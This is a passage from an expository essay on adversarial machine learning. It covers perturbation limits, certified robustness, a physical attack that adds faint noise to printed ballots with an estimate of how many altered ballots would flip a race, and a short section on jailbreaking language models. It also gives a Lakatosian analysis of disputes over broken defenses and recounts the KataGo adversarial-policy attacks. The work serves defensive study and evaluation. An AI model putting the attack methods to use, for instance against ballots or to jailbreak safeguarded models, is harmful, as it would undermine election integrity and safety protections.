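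Some researchers have made the attacker's knowledge more realistic without changing the limit on perturbation size. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, call white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems because companies guard their models' parameters. They consider transfer attacks, which are built on a different model, the most realistic threat. In tests of nine attacks across 181 models, attacks on defended models worked better when they had been built on a defended model too. Earlier tests had built attacks only on undefended models, so they could underestimate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

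Fenaux and colleagues limited l-infinity changes to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, the values that RobustBench uses. They explain that without a limit, an attacker could destroy the image's meaning. That is a reason to have some limit, but it doesn't show that a real attacker would have to stay within these values.

### Certificates and security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue in *Position* (ICML 2025) that even proven robustness does not yet amount to security. A deployed system has no correct label to check its answer against, and the input may already be an adversarial example with its own robustness certificate, like those the Shadow Attack produces.

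They also calculate how much of a certificate remains if the attacker uses a different norm. For inputs with d values, a certificate of radius rₚ in the lp norm covers lq changes only up to

r_q = min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × rₚ

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. An l2 certificate of 0.5 therefore covers l-infinity changes only up to 0.009, or about 2.3/255, which is less than a third of the usual limit.

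Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers skip the region where a search is sure to fail. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This would do little to stop a white-box attacker, who can calculate the same certificates.

Cullen and colleagues are more worried that words like "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protection, so that certificates become "security theater". They agree with the objection that partial protection is still an improvement, but expect it to make people complacent. To the objection that certificates are currently meant for specialists, who understand the limits, they answer that non-specialists who depend on the systems may not. Both answers are predictions about how people will behave. Cullen and colleagues also say that certification research is still at an early stage of technical readiness,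 so few users can have been misled so far.

Critics of norm-bounded threat models accept the proofs that a model's answer will stay the same if every attacker stays inside the certified ball. But the proofs cover only attacks inside that ball, so a defender needs a reason, drawn from the particular system, to believe that attackers will stay there.

### A limit chosen for ballots

Elections may provide such a reason. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) studies models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. The researchers trained their own models and did not attack any used in US elections.

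Their attacker breaks into a company that prints ballots and adds noise to the empty bubble beside one candidate's name. The attacker knows the model's parameters, which is more plausible than usual because US voting equipment standards forbid manufacturers from making their specifications proprietary. The noise has to be faint, or voters might notice the tampering.

To set the limits, Kamal and colleagues showed printed examples at six noise levels to six US election security experts. The experts chose the levels they considered imperceptible by majority vote, settling on 16/255 in l-infinity, 20 in l1, 2 in l2 and a single changed pixel in l0. Asking experts is a much better basis for ε than copying it from an earlier paper. But the levels were widely spaced. The next l-infinity level was 32/255, so the experts' real threshold could be anywhere between the two. In l0 the next level was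 ten pixels, and the single pixel they allowed had almost no effect on the printed ballots.

The researchers printed and scanned 1,000 bubbles for each attack, half blank and half filled. They cleaned the scans with a network that removes printing noise and then ran the models on the cleaned scans. The table gives the accuracy on printed bubbles.

| Model | Unaltered | l-infinity 16/255 | l1 20 | l2 2 |
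|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (a simple linear model) | 97.7% | 58.3% | 60.3% | 55.2% |
| VGG-16 | 97.2% | 100% | 70.8% | 94.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 97.6% | 100% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| CaiT | 99.4% | 54.0% | 50.1% | 50.3% |

CaiT, the largest model, did worst, scoring 50%. Kamal and colleagues say that models commonly misread every blank bubble as filled while still reading every filled one correctly, so the 50% does not come from random guessing. An attacker who only alters blank bubbles would then succeed every time.

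The l-infinity attack reduced the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 to 0% on digital images, but after printing, both models scored higher on the attacked bubbles than on unaltered ones. As with Sabre's speech classifier, accuracy that rises under attack can't be the true worst case. The attack was designed on digital images, and one that accounted for the printer and the noise-removing network might do better.

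Kamal and colleagues also worked out how many ballots an attacker would need. Suppose candidate B leads candidate A by a share Δ of all ballots and has a share p_B of the vote. The attacker puts noise in A's bubble. If the voter leaves the race blank, the machine counts a vote for A. If the voter chooses B, the machine sees two marks, and the calculation assumes that officials discard the vote. On average, the lead disappears when the share of altered ballots reaches

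Δ / (1 + Δ − p_B)

If B leads by 49% to 48% and 3% of voters leave the race blank, this comes to 1.9% of ballots. With 100,000 voters, the full formula, which accounts for random variation, gives about 2.9% for a 95% chance of changing the winner. Both figures assume the machine reads every altered blank bubble as filled.

This is close to the case that Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find in 2018. The attacker has to start from a particular ballot and has a reason to keep the change faint. But voters have no clean copy to compare it with, so the noise only has to pass for something innocent, such as dust or poor printing. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, that is closer to a non-suspicious input than to an indistinguishable one. The error can also be corrected outside the model, since people counting the paper ballots by hand would see that the bubbles were blank.

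### Language models

Researchers have no agreed norm for limiting attacks on language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards. For images, a distance limit keeps an attacker from simply replacing a cat with a dog, but a language model should never give instructions for building a bomb, whatever the input. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on adversarial research in the era of large language models, concludes that there is no meaningful bound on the attacker, who may write anything and in some threat models may even retrain the model. Success is also harder to measure, because "harmful" has no formal definition and researchers often leave the decision to another language model, which can make mistakes or be attacked itself. Companies may update their models without notice, so others can't always repeat a test. Rando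 and colleagues, who include Carlini and Tramèr, still see value in demonstrating attacks on real systems when the potential harm is clear. For scientific progress, they recommend narrower, formal problems like lp robustness, which remains unsolved after a decade of work.

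## Does Lakatos's protective belt explain these disputes?

When an attack breaks a defense, the defense's designers rarely give up the idea of a robust classifier. They question how large a change the attacker was allowed to make, the norm used to measure it, or what the attacker knew, or they argue that the altered images no longer show what the originals did. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, described physicists and mathematicians who responded to contrary evidence in similar ways. He thought such responses were often justified, and he proposed a test for identifying the ones that were not.

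Lakatos wrote about planets, atoms and polyhedra, so applying his terms to image classifiers is an interpretation. His test sorts these disputes quite well, but his explanation of why theories survive contrary evidence fits them less well, because a claim about one defense is much easier to refute than Newton's theory of gravity.

### The planet that strayed

In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos imagines a physicist before Einstein who uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet. The planet strays from that path. The physicist suggests that an unknown planet is pulling it off course, calculates where that planet must be, and waits three years for a telescope big enough to see it. When the telescope shows nothing, the physicist suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet and asks for a satellite to look for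 the cloud. When the satellite detects no cloud, the physicist suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments, but a second satellite detects no magnetic field. Then someone thinks of another explanation or everyone forgets the matter, and either way nobody counts the planet's path as evidence against Newton's laws.

The physicist has made no mistake in logic. Newton's laws alone don't predict where a planet will be. The prediction also needs assumptions about masses, positions and instruments, so the argument runs:

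1. If Newton's laws and all the other assumptions are true, the planet will follow path P.
2. The planet does not follow path P.
3. Therefore Newton's laws are false, or at least one of the other assumptions is.

Logic doesn't determine which to give up. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine. The problem is especially severe here because the physicist also has to assume that nothing else in the universe is affecting the planet, which nobody can check.

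Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, used the problem to explain how scientists work over long periods. He described a research programme as a series of theories that share a hard core, such as Newton's laws, which the researchers have decided not to give up. A protective belt of other assumptions, such as the number of planets or the accuracy of a telescope, surrounds the hard core. When a prediction fails, researchers revise the belt.

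Protecting a theory from contrary evidence sometimes works out well. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, but chlorine's was measured at 35.5. Prout's supporters replied that chemists had not yet purified their samples completely, and looked for better methods. Nearly a century later, Ernest Rutherford's school realized that two kinds of atom can have different weights and still behave identically in every chemical reaction, so no chemical method could have separated them.

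Without some restriction, researchers could protect any theory this way. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) therefore judges revisions by their new predictions. A revision is theoretically progressive if the new version predicts something unexpected that the old one did not. It is empirically progressive if some of the new predictions come true. A series of revisions that meets both conditions is progressive, and any other series is degenerating. The imaginary physicist met the first condition every time by predicting what a telescope or satellite would find, but none of those predictions came true. Lakatos required predictions to succeed only now and then, not at every step.

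The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives Lakatos's favorite examples. Newton's theory enabled Edmond Halley to predict when and where a comet would return, and 72 years later it did. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialized society. When it happened in Russia instead, they explained it afterward, and Lakatos complained that their explanations never led to a successful new prediction.

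### Euler's formula and the hollow cube

Lakatos had already studied how mathematicians respond to counterexamples. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, has a teacher and pupils argue about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If a polyhedron has V corners, E edges and F faces, Leonhard Euler's formula is

V − E + F = 2

An ordinary cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that goes back to the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy. The teacher imagines that the cube's surface is thin rubber, cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat, which leaves 8 − 12 + 5 = 1. The teacher then draws a diagonal across each of the five remaining faces. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total is still 1 (8 − 17 + 10). Next, the teacher removes the triangles one at a time from the outside, in an order that keeps the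 total the same. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Putting back the missing face brings the total to 2.

A pupil then suggests a cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside it. The inner and outer surfaces each have 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces comes to 4 for the whole solid. Other pupils find more exceptions.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
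|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubic hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Square picture frame with mitered corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cube with a smaller cube on top | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |

One pupil wants to abandon the formula. Another replies that the hollow cube is a "monster" and not a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a surface and this is two surfaces. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. This pupil changes the definition again for each new counterexample, until a classmate suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that satisfies Euler's formula. No counterexample could then refute the formula, but only because it would be true by definition.

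A third pupil admits that the hollow cube is a real exception and restricts the formula to polyhedra without hollows. The pupil then has to exclude tunnels too, because of the picture frame. Lakatos calls this exception-barring. The pupil tires of excluding cases one by one and restricts the formula to convex polyhedra, which have no dents, tunnels or hollows. The teacher objects that this may leave out many solids for which the formula is true, and that the pupil still hasn't looked at why the proof failed.

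The teacher's own method, lemma-incorporation, starts by finding the lemma, or step in the proof, that the counterexample breaks. The hollow cube breaks the first step because, with a face removed, the rest is in two separate pieces and can't be stretched flat. The teacher makes this step a condition, so the formula now covers every polyhedron that can be stretched flat once a face is removed. The small cube on top of a larger one meets that condition but breaks the next step. The larger cube's top face is a ring around the smaller cube, and one line across a ring doesn't cut it in two. The teacher adds a second condition, that a diagonal must always divide a face. Both conditions come from the proof, so they explain why the excluded solids are exceptions.

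### The belt around robustness

In research on adversarial examples, the hard core might be the belief that classifiers can be made reliable under small changes to their input. Nobody can test this belief by itself, because it doesn't specify a classifier or what counts as a small change. No number of broken defenses can refute it either, since the next defense might work.

The belt would then contain epsilon, the norm, the attacker's knowledge and the assumption that a permitted change never alters the correct label. Specifying these lets researchers make testable claims. For example, any attacker could try to refute Mądry and colleagues' claim about their MNIST classifier by changing each pixel by up to 0.3.

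Lakatos measures a theory's content by what it forbids, and this works well for robustness claims. Suppose a defense's authors claim that robust accuracy R is at least a against every attacker in a set S. A claim of at least a′ against a larger set S′ that contains all of S, with a′ no lower than a, forbids everything that the first claim does, because

R(S) ≥ R(S′) ≥ a′ ≥ a

The second claim therefore has at least as much content as the first. But if a defense's authors weaken their claim after a break, by covering fewer attackers or giving a lower figure, they keep only part of what they claimed before.

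This comparison doesn't work if the new claim replaces an l-infinity limit with an l2 limit, because at the usual limits each ball allows changes that the other forbids. The new claim should then be judged by whether it predicts something the old one did not, and whether tests confirm that prediction.

Lakatos originally required predictions to be about something not already known. By that rule, surviving a published attack would not count in a new defense's favor. He later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's amendment that a known fact can count as new evidence for a programme if the programme's core was not designed to explain it. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit disagreed with Newton's theory, and Einstein's theory explained the orbit though it wasn't built to do so. Similarly, surviving an old attack is some evidence for a defense if the developers didn't tune the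 defense against that attack.

### Judging the revisions

Stanislav Fort complained that the code for the attack on the multi-resolution ensemble let changes exceed the declared limit of 8/255. Like the physicist who blamed a magnetic field, he questioned the instrument rather than the theory. His complaint implied that the attack would do less damage once the code enforced the limit. That prediction was correct, so the objection passes Lakatos's test, although it didn't save the published figures. Fort's fallback claim, that the defense keeps "non-trivial" robustness, does worse on the same test. It has much less content than a claim of 48%, and without a number it is unclear what would refute it.

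The l1 attack on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST classifier didn't require them to revise anything, since their claim had been about l-infinity from the start. Later work on training against several norms is a better case for Lakatos's test. Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained CIFAR-10 model was slightly less accurate against l-infinity attacks than a model trained only on those, but they could claim that it also resisted l1 attacks, which the l-infinity model could not withstand. Their tests supported the claim, so the change was progressive in Lakatos's terms.

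Changing the attacker's knowledge has a worse record. After Sabre was broken, its authors said they had meant it to resist only the attacks they had tested. That is only part of the original claim, so it predicts nothing new, and the first break had already refuted it. The authors also said they had always intended a rounding step that their paper left out. In Lakatos's dialogue on Euler's formula, the teacher is tempted to do something similar after a pupil finds a gap in the proof, but decides that honesty rules out making "surreptitious changes in my position by sentences starting with 'I meant'" and openly replaces the faulty step.

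Guo and colleagues suggested that image quilting might be stronger if some details were secret. This suggestion is different because it could become progressive if they made it specific enough to test and the defense then passed.

The fixed-label assumption resembles what Lakatos called a hidden lemma, a step so obvious that nobody thinks to state it. When Fort argued that some successful attacks on the ensemble had turned a house into a road, the attackers could have dismissed this as monster-barring, since it removes awkward images from the count. But people can check the claim without knowing how the model classified the images. Three people and GPT-4 rejected 727 of the 2,629 images that had fooled a different CIFAR-10 model. The claim that some attacks change the label therefore led to a correct prediction. No such evidence supports the stronger claim that label changes explain most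 of the ensemble's losses.

Even that count incorporated only half of the lemma. The checkers looked at images the model had got wrong and removed those whose label had changed, which can only raise the score. A full correction would also count invariance-based adversarial examples against the model, which would lower it. Removing exceptions only where they lower the score is closer to exception-barring than to lemma-incorporation.

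Certified defenses come closest to the teacher's method. In randomized smoothing, the proof determines the radius of the guarantee, and Cohen and colleagues showed that this radius can't be made larger without knowing more about the classifier. Most other defenses use a conventional limit such as 8/255, much as the pupil retreated to convex polyhedra. Such a limit can be sensible, but the way the defense works doesn't explain why its robustness should end there.

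### Where the comparison with physics fails

Newton's theory was hard to refute because nobody could rule out an unseen planet. A claim about one defense can't be protected this way, because the classifier is a computer program, the images are lists of numbers, and the claim covers every attacker who stays within the limit on changes to the image. When an attack succeeds, researchers can check the size of the changes, the model and the labels. The Duhem–Quine problem still arises, as the bug in the ensemble attack showed, but that case took a few weeks to resolve, whereas a physicist could search for hidden causes indefinitely.

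A limit that authors declare in advance also differs from the physicist's dust cloud, which the physicist introduced to explain a failure that had already happened. Mądry and colleagues published their 0.3 limit before anyone attacked the model, so it is part of what they claimed. It becomes part of a protective belt only if they change it in response to an attack.

Lakatos also held that scientists should not consider a theory falsified until a better one is available. That may be good advice about theories of gravity, since astronomers could predict very little without one, but it doesn't suit defenses. An attack that reduces a defense's accuracy to 0% refutes a claim of 75% whether or not the attackers have a better defense, and people who relied on the broken defense can go back to an ordinary or adversarially trained classifier.

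Lakatos would probably have accepted this, because he thought the words "scientific" and "unscientific" applied to a series of theories rather than to any single one. A single defense is a limited engineering claim, and the nearest thing to a research programme would be a family of defenses that share an idea.

Adversarial training is a good example of a progressive family. The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about seven points between Croce and colleagues' first published ranking and the April 2026 copy, under strong attacks both times. Defenses that filter, round or randomize the input look much more like a degenerating family. Researchers have repeatedly reported high accuracy for them, only for attackers who adapted to each new defense to reduce it to nearly zero. Examples range from the 2018 defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke to Sabre in 2024.

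The grouping is open to question, though. Newton's followers knew they were defending the same laws, while image quilting and Sabre weren't developed as parts of a shared project. A critic who groups them together has partly decided the verdict by choosing which defenses to include.

Attackers have a protective belt too. The team that broke the ensemble later chose a milder title for its paper, and so did Sharma and Chen. Both revisions made the claims weaker but more accurate. Under Lakatos's test, the gain in accuracy doesn't count as progress, because progress requires new predictions and not the withdrawal of false ones.

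The planet story describes attackers better than defenders. An attacker who finds no adversarial examples seldom concludes that there are none. The attacker may instead guess that the gradients are misleading, and replace part of the defense with a simpler function. If that fails, the attacker may guess that the defense's random choices are obscuring the search direction, and average over hundreds of them. After that, the attacker tries more search steps, more starting points and a different loss. Each change tests a guess about a hidden obstacle, and for most defenses one of the guesses has been right.

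Nearly four years of such guesses mostly failed on Mądry's MNIST model. An attacker could still believe that a better method would find many more adversarial examples. No failed search would disprove this, but a certificate could, at least for the images it covers. Lakatos's physicist could never have had an equivalent proof that the unseen planet isn't there.

### When should researchers give up?

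Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and close friend of Lakatos, objected that Lakatos allowed a degenerating programme to recover, as Prout's did, but never said how long its supporters may wait. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he posed a dilemma. If scientists must abandon a programme once it degenerates, they will sometimes abandon one that was about to recover. If they may continue as long as they like, the method forbids nothing, and Lakatos's position is no stricter than Feyerabend's own "Anything goes" position.

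Lakatos replied that his task was to appraise programmes, not to tell scientists or funders what to do. Supporters of a degenerating programme could carry on as long as they were honest about its failures. Feyerabend compared this to a police force that may call people criminals but can never arrest anyone. *Lakatos, Reason and History* quotes a passage in which Lakatos gives philosophy of science a stronger role, as "a watchdog of scientific standards" that tries to overrule the excuses of degenerating programmes. The encyclopedia article finds no developed answer to the dilemma in Lakatos's surviving letters to Feyerabend and considers the problem still open.

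One of Lakatos's judgments shows the risk of judging research programmes strictly. In 1974 his colleague Peter Urbach argued, with his encouragement, that the attempt to explain group differences in average IQ by environment was a degenerating programme. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported large differences in IQ between generations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme moved ahead of its rival.

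Feyerabend's objection matters less for defenses than for physics, because researchers and users have different decisions to make. A researcher who spends another five years on input filters risks mainly their own time and a funder's money, and might find something. A company that needs a malware detector this year can't wait to see whether the approach recovers. It needs to know how well a particular version holds up against the best attacks available now. For that purpose, a defense that fails against those attacks is broken, even if a later one based on the same idea works.

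In his reply, Lakatos does make one demand of researchers who continue, which is to keep an honest record of the predictions that failed. For a defense, that means leaving the old accuracy figure visible next to the result of the attack that refuted it.

Steady progress on a score isn't always enough either. In a 1968 essay on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Lakatos complained that Carnap had set out to show how evidence supports scientific theories and ended up with technical papers about drawing colored balls from an urn. Carnap was solving problems, but increasingly ones that his own work had created. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar complaint that lp robustness went from a toy problem to a goal in itself.

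Lakatos didn't object to a change of problem if the new one was at least as interesting as the old. The discovery that networks can learn from patterns in small perturbations that people can't see arguably meets that standard. The case is weaker for another half a percentage point of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, unless the gain comes from an idea that also helps against changes outside that limit.

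## How can a break be made harder to dispute?

Attackers can prevent most disputes by keeping to the norm, epsilon and attacker knowledge that the defenders declared, so that nobody can object that they tested a different claim. They also need to describe their own result precisely, because it is a claim too.

### Saying exactly what was broken

Athalye and colleagues made their abstract more precise between versions. In February 2018 they described a case study of "all defenses accepted to ICLR 2018" and reported that seven of the eight relied on obfuscated gradients and that their new attacks circumvented all seven. The final abstract covers only defenses that claimed white-box security and had no certificate. Of these nine, they report breaking six completely and one partially "in the original threat model each paper considers".

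According to the slides for Athalye and colleagues' talk, the conference had 13 defense papers, so the word "all" was easy to object to. Researchers with a certified defense could have complained that no attack had refuted their proof. The new wording also changes the reader's impression, since seven out of eight sounds like nearly every defense at the conference, but the six complete breaks were fewer than half of the 13.

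The slides also report that the attackers only partially broke Defense-GAN on MNIST and could not break Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at all. The attackers offered both defenses as challenges to other researchers.

### How often defenders accept a break

Disputed breaks leave a longer public record than accepted ones, which makes them look more common than they are. In their 2020 study, Tramèr and colleagues attacked all thirteen defenses under the threat model each had claimed, always a white-box attacker with an lp limit. Before submitting the paper, they contacted the researchers behind each defense and offered to share code or adversarial examples. Twelve of the thirteen groups replied, and all twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked.

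None of the twelve replies contained an objection, but with such a small sample, the true rate of objections could still be as high as about one in five. Tramèr and colleagues also chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, not at random, and they summarize the replies without quoting them. Still, the result suggests that disputes are uncommon when attackers respect the declared limits and show defenders their evidence first.

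Tramèr and colleagues were also careful not to claim too much. One of the thirteen defenses trains a separate detector for each class, and its developers had tested two ways of using the detectors. The new attacks lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11% for one and from 55% to 37% for the other. Tramèr and colleagues thought these figures were close to the defense's true robust accuracy, partly because more search steps and ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. For another defense, ME-Net, they said that they had not tested the most compute-intensive version, which would have taken about ten years of processor time to train.

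### Checking the attack

Attack code can contain bugs, as the attack on the multi-resolution ensemble did. In their corrected paper, Zhang and colleagues recommend using two separate programs. One searches for adversarial examples and saves them to disk. The other loads the saved images and tests them against the original defense and data. The second program contains no search code, so a bug in the search can't carry over into the test.

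*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack on an image as successful only if the altered image fools the model and stays within the limit on how much it can be changed. The checking program should require both.

Checking only the final images lets attackers search however they like. One attack in the corrected ensemble paper deliberately starts outside the limit. It allows changes of up to 3ε for the first 30% of its steps and 2ε for the next 30%, then returns to ε for the rest. Someone reading the code might suspect another bug, but measuring the saved images would show whether they are within ε.

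A low accuracy figure could also come from a badly trained copy of the defense. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the ensemble with its developers' code and first ran the developers' evaluation. The results were in line with those published for that code. Because the defense makes random choices, they repeated every test ten times and reported the average and the spread.

An independent attack also makes a break harder to dispute, because two separately written programs are unlikely to contain the same bug. The corrected paper added an evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, who used a different search algorithm. Their attack left the defense with 13.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100, two to three points more than the original team's repaired attack. The two attacks could still miss the same adversarial examples, because both searched a version of the defense with its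 voting rule replaced by a simple average.

Public code lets others find what the attackers missed. Athalye and colleagues ended their slides by asking whether they had got it right. They said they had reproduced the original claims against the original attacks and had shown the results to the defenses' authors, but they conceded that they might still be wrong and pointed readers to their code.

### Testing whether an attack is strong enough

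A weak attack causes the opposite problem by making a defense look more robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues used a test, devised by Zimmermann and colleagues, that gives an attack a problem with a known solution. The tester replaces the defended model's last layer and retrains it so that every test image has an adversarial example within the limit. If the attack fails to find one for an image, the attack is at fault.

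The ensemble's original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time. Its developers could have run the test before publishing, without inventing a new attack. A perfect score would have been weaker evidence about the evaluation than these failures were, since an attack may solve the modified problem and still fail on the original one.

Cinà and colleagues used a benchmark called AttackBench to compare attacks on a larger scale. They ran 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and gave every attack the same computing budget. For each network, they recorded the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each epsilon. These results form a curve. An attack scores 100% if it matches the curve everywhere, and its score drops the further its results lie above the curve.

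Cinà and colleagues ran an attack called APGD on CIFAR-10 using two software libraries. It scored 90.9% with AdvLib's version and 26% with ART's. They say such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A paper that reports using APGD should therefore also name the library and the settings, so that readers can judge how strong the test was.

The scores are relative to the best of the attacks tested, so an adversarial example that all 102 miss doesn't lower any attack's score. A high score on nine existing networks also doesn't guarantee that the attack will work on a new defense with an unusual design.

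### What defenders should state beforehand

Defenders should publish the norm, the epsilon, what the attacker knows and the accuracy they expect before anyone attacks. In their slides, Athalye and colleagues insist that the threat model assume an attacker who has read the paper. They also say that a defense usually makes no progress by "making the attacker think more", because a threat model doesn't restrict how the attacker approaches the problem.

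If a defense makes random choices, its developers should also say how many tries the attacker gets. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier that sometimes changed its answer when they resubmitted the same unaltered image, and it was wrong on 5% to 10% of these repeats. With a 5% chance of error per try, an attacker who submits one image 14 times is more likely than not to see a mistake. Whether this is a break depends on whether the threat model allows repeated tries. The developers could make the answers steadier by averaging over more random samples, but each answer would take longer.

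Results at several epsilons let readers check whether the defenders' own attacks were strong enough. In the defenders' published results for that same classifier, accuracy stayed above zero at l-infinity limits of 0.5 on MNIST and 25/255 on CIFAR-10. As with Sabre, the result at 0.5 was a sign that the attacks were too weak.

The k-winners-take-all defense keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Its paper had no graph of accuracy against epsilon, which made the misleading gradients harder for Tramèr and colleagues to spot. The paper claimed 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained version at an epsilon of 8/255. An attack that averaged gradients over 20,000 random changes to each image reduced this to 0.16%.

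Comparing attacks designed for different norms is another way to check an attack's strength. Some of the attacks on k-winners-take-all minimized l2 distance, although the paper measured accuracy under an l-infinity limit. Such attacks should do much worse than ones designed for l-infinity, but their results were often within a few percentage points, which was a reason to doubt the strength of the l-infinity attacks.

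Detailed results can also expose mistakes in the code. In a paper on detecting adversarial examples, one version of projected gradient descent succeeded 8.5% of the time and another, with a different loss, over 32%. These two losses normally give success rates within a few points of each other, so Tramèr and colleagues looked at the code. The code left out the standard step of using only the sign of each gradient value. The developers said that they had intended this, but their paper had not defined the method. Tramèr and colleagues restored the step and designed a search for this detector. With these changes, they reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without the detector flagging any of their images.

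They could make this check because the developers had released their code. The developers of all thirteen defenses had either released their code or supplied it on request.

### What leaderboards settle

A public ranking such as RobustBench removes several grounds for dispute. It sets one norm and one epsilon for every model in a category and runs the same attacks on the same test images, so defenders can't choose an easier limit or claim that a rival faced an easier test.

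A ranking's weakness is that its standard attacks are fixed. Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack's developers had tested four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied in 2020. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two of the four, and Tramèr and colleagues broke both completely.

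AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to many defenses, including detectors that reject suspicious inputs. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated tool can replace an attack designed for the defense being tested. RobustBench partly makes up for this by listing results from stronger attacks, as it did for MeanSparse. For a new kind of defense, however, the standard attacks are only a first check.

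### Answering an objection by experiment

Attackers can sometimes answer a specific objection by repeating the attack under conditions where the objection no longer applies. Researchers did this with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The attacker could only play legal moves, so the attack involved no images and no lp norm.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo. They looked for programs that beat KataGo but lost to weaker players, since such a program would be exploiting a particular flaw rather than simply playing better Go. The programs they trained did lose to human amateurs.

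In Go, players take turns placing stones, capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. The game ends when both players pass. Human players then agree which remaining stones are doomed and remove them. Wang and colleagues scored games under Tromp-Taylor rules, which computers can apply automatically. Under these rules, most doomed stones stay on the board, and a player is awarded an empty area only if no enemy stones border it.

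In their first method, the pass attack, the adversary took one corner, left a few doomed stones in KataGo's much larger area, and passed. KataGo usually passed too, although it could easily have captured the stray stones. It then lost most of its territory because those stones were still on the board. The pass attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, which means KataGo chose moves without examining how the game might continue.

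Many Go players were unimpressed. In *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one wrote that calling this a successful attack "rings a bit hollow", because KataGo had passed in a position that people would score as a win for it. Another accused the attackers of "abusing those technicalities".

Part of the objection was wrong. Critics said that KataGo had trained under different rules, which let it leave doomed stones uncaptured. But those rules allowed this only inside territory whose surrounding stones were provably safe from capture, and the positions in the published games didn't qualify. The player who had called the result hollow checked this and withdrew the claim.

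Other criticisms were stronger. Human opponents would probably prefer KataGo to pass in such positions, and a little search stopped the mistake. An early abstract had reported a win rate above 80% against KataGo with 64 visits per move, where each visit examines one possible continuation. David Wu, KataGo's creator, could not reproduce the losing passes when KataGo used even a tiny amount of search. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, later put the pass attack's limit at around 8 visits.

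Wang and colleagues then removed the disputed behavior. They patched KataGo so that it could pass only when all its legal moves were inside territory it could not lose. The pass attack lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They then trained a new attacker against this version, and it learned a different method, the cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The capture decides the game, so the outcome no longer depends on how the rules treat doomed stones.

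| Opponent of the cyclic attack | Visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched KataGo | no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo with 4,096 visits is already stronger than any human player. Control games against the unpatched version ruled out the objection that the patch had created the weakness. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, then learned the cyclic attack from the game records. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, playing in ordinary conditions without a computer's help. Wu and other members of the computer Go community independently confirmed the weakness. A commenter on LessWrong wrote that the new attack addressed the concern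 about winning on a technicality.

The cyclic attack didn't settle whether the pass attack was a fair test. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) still defend the pass attack in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, arguing that KataGo's design includes nothing about how people play, so it was largely luck that human rules hid the flaw. But the disagreement matters much less because the cyclic attack supports the broader claim about superhuman programs without relying on the scoring rule.

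In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on positions from the cyclic attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version using 32 visits. After further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same version using 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that another cyclic attacker won 56% of games against a later version of KataGo using 65,536 visits.
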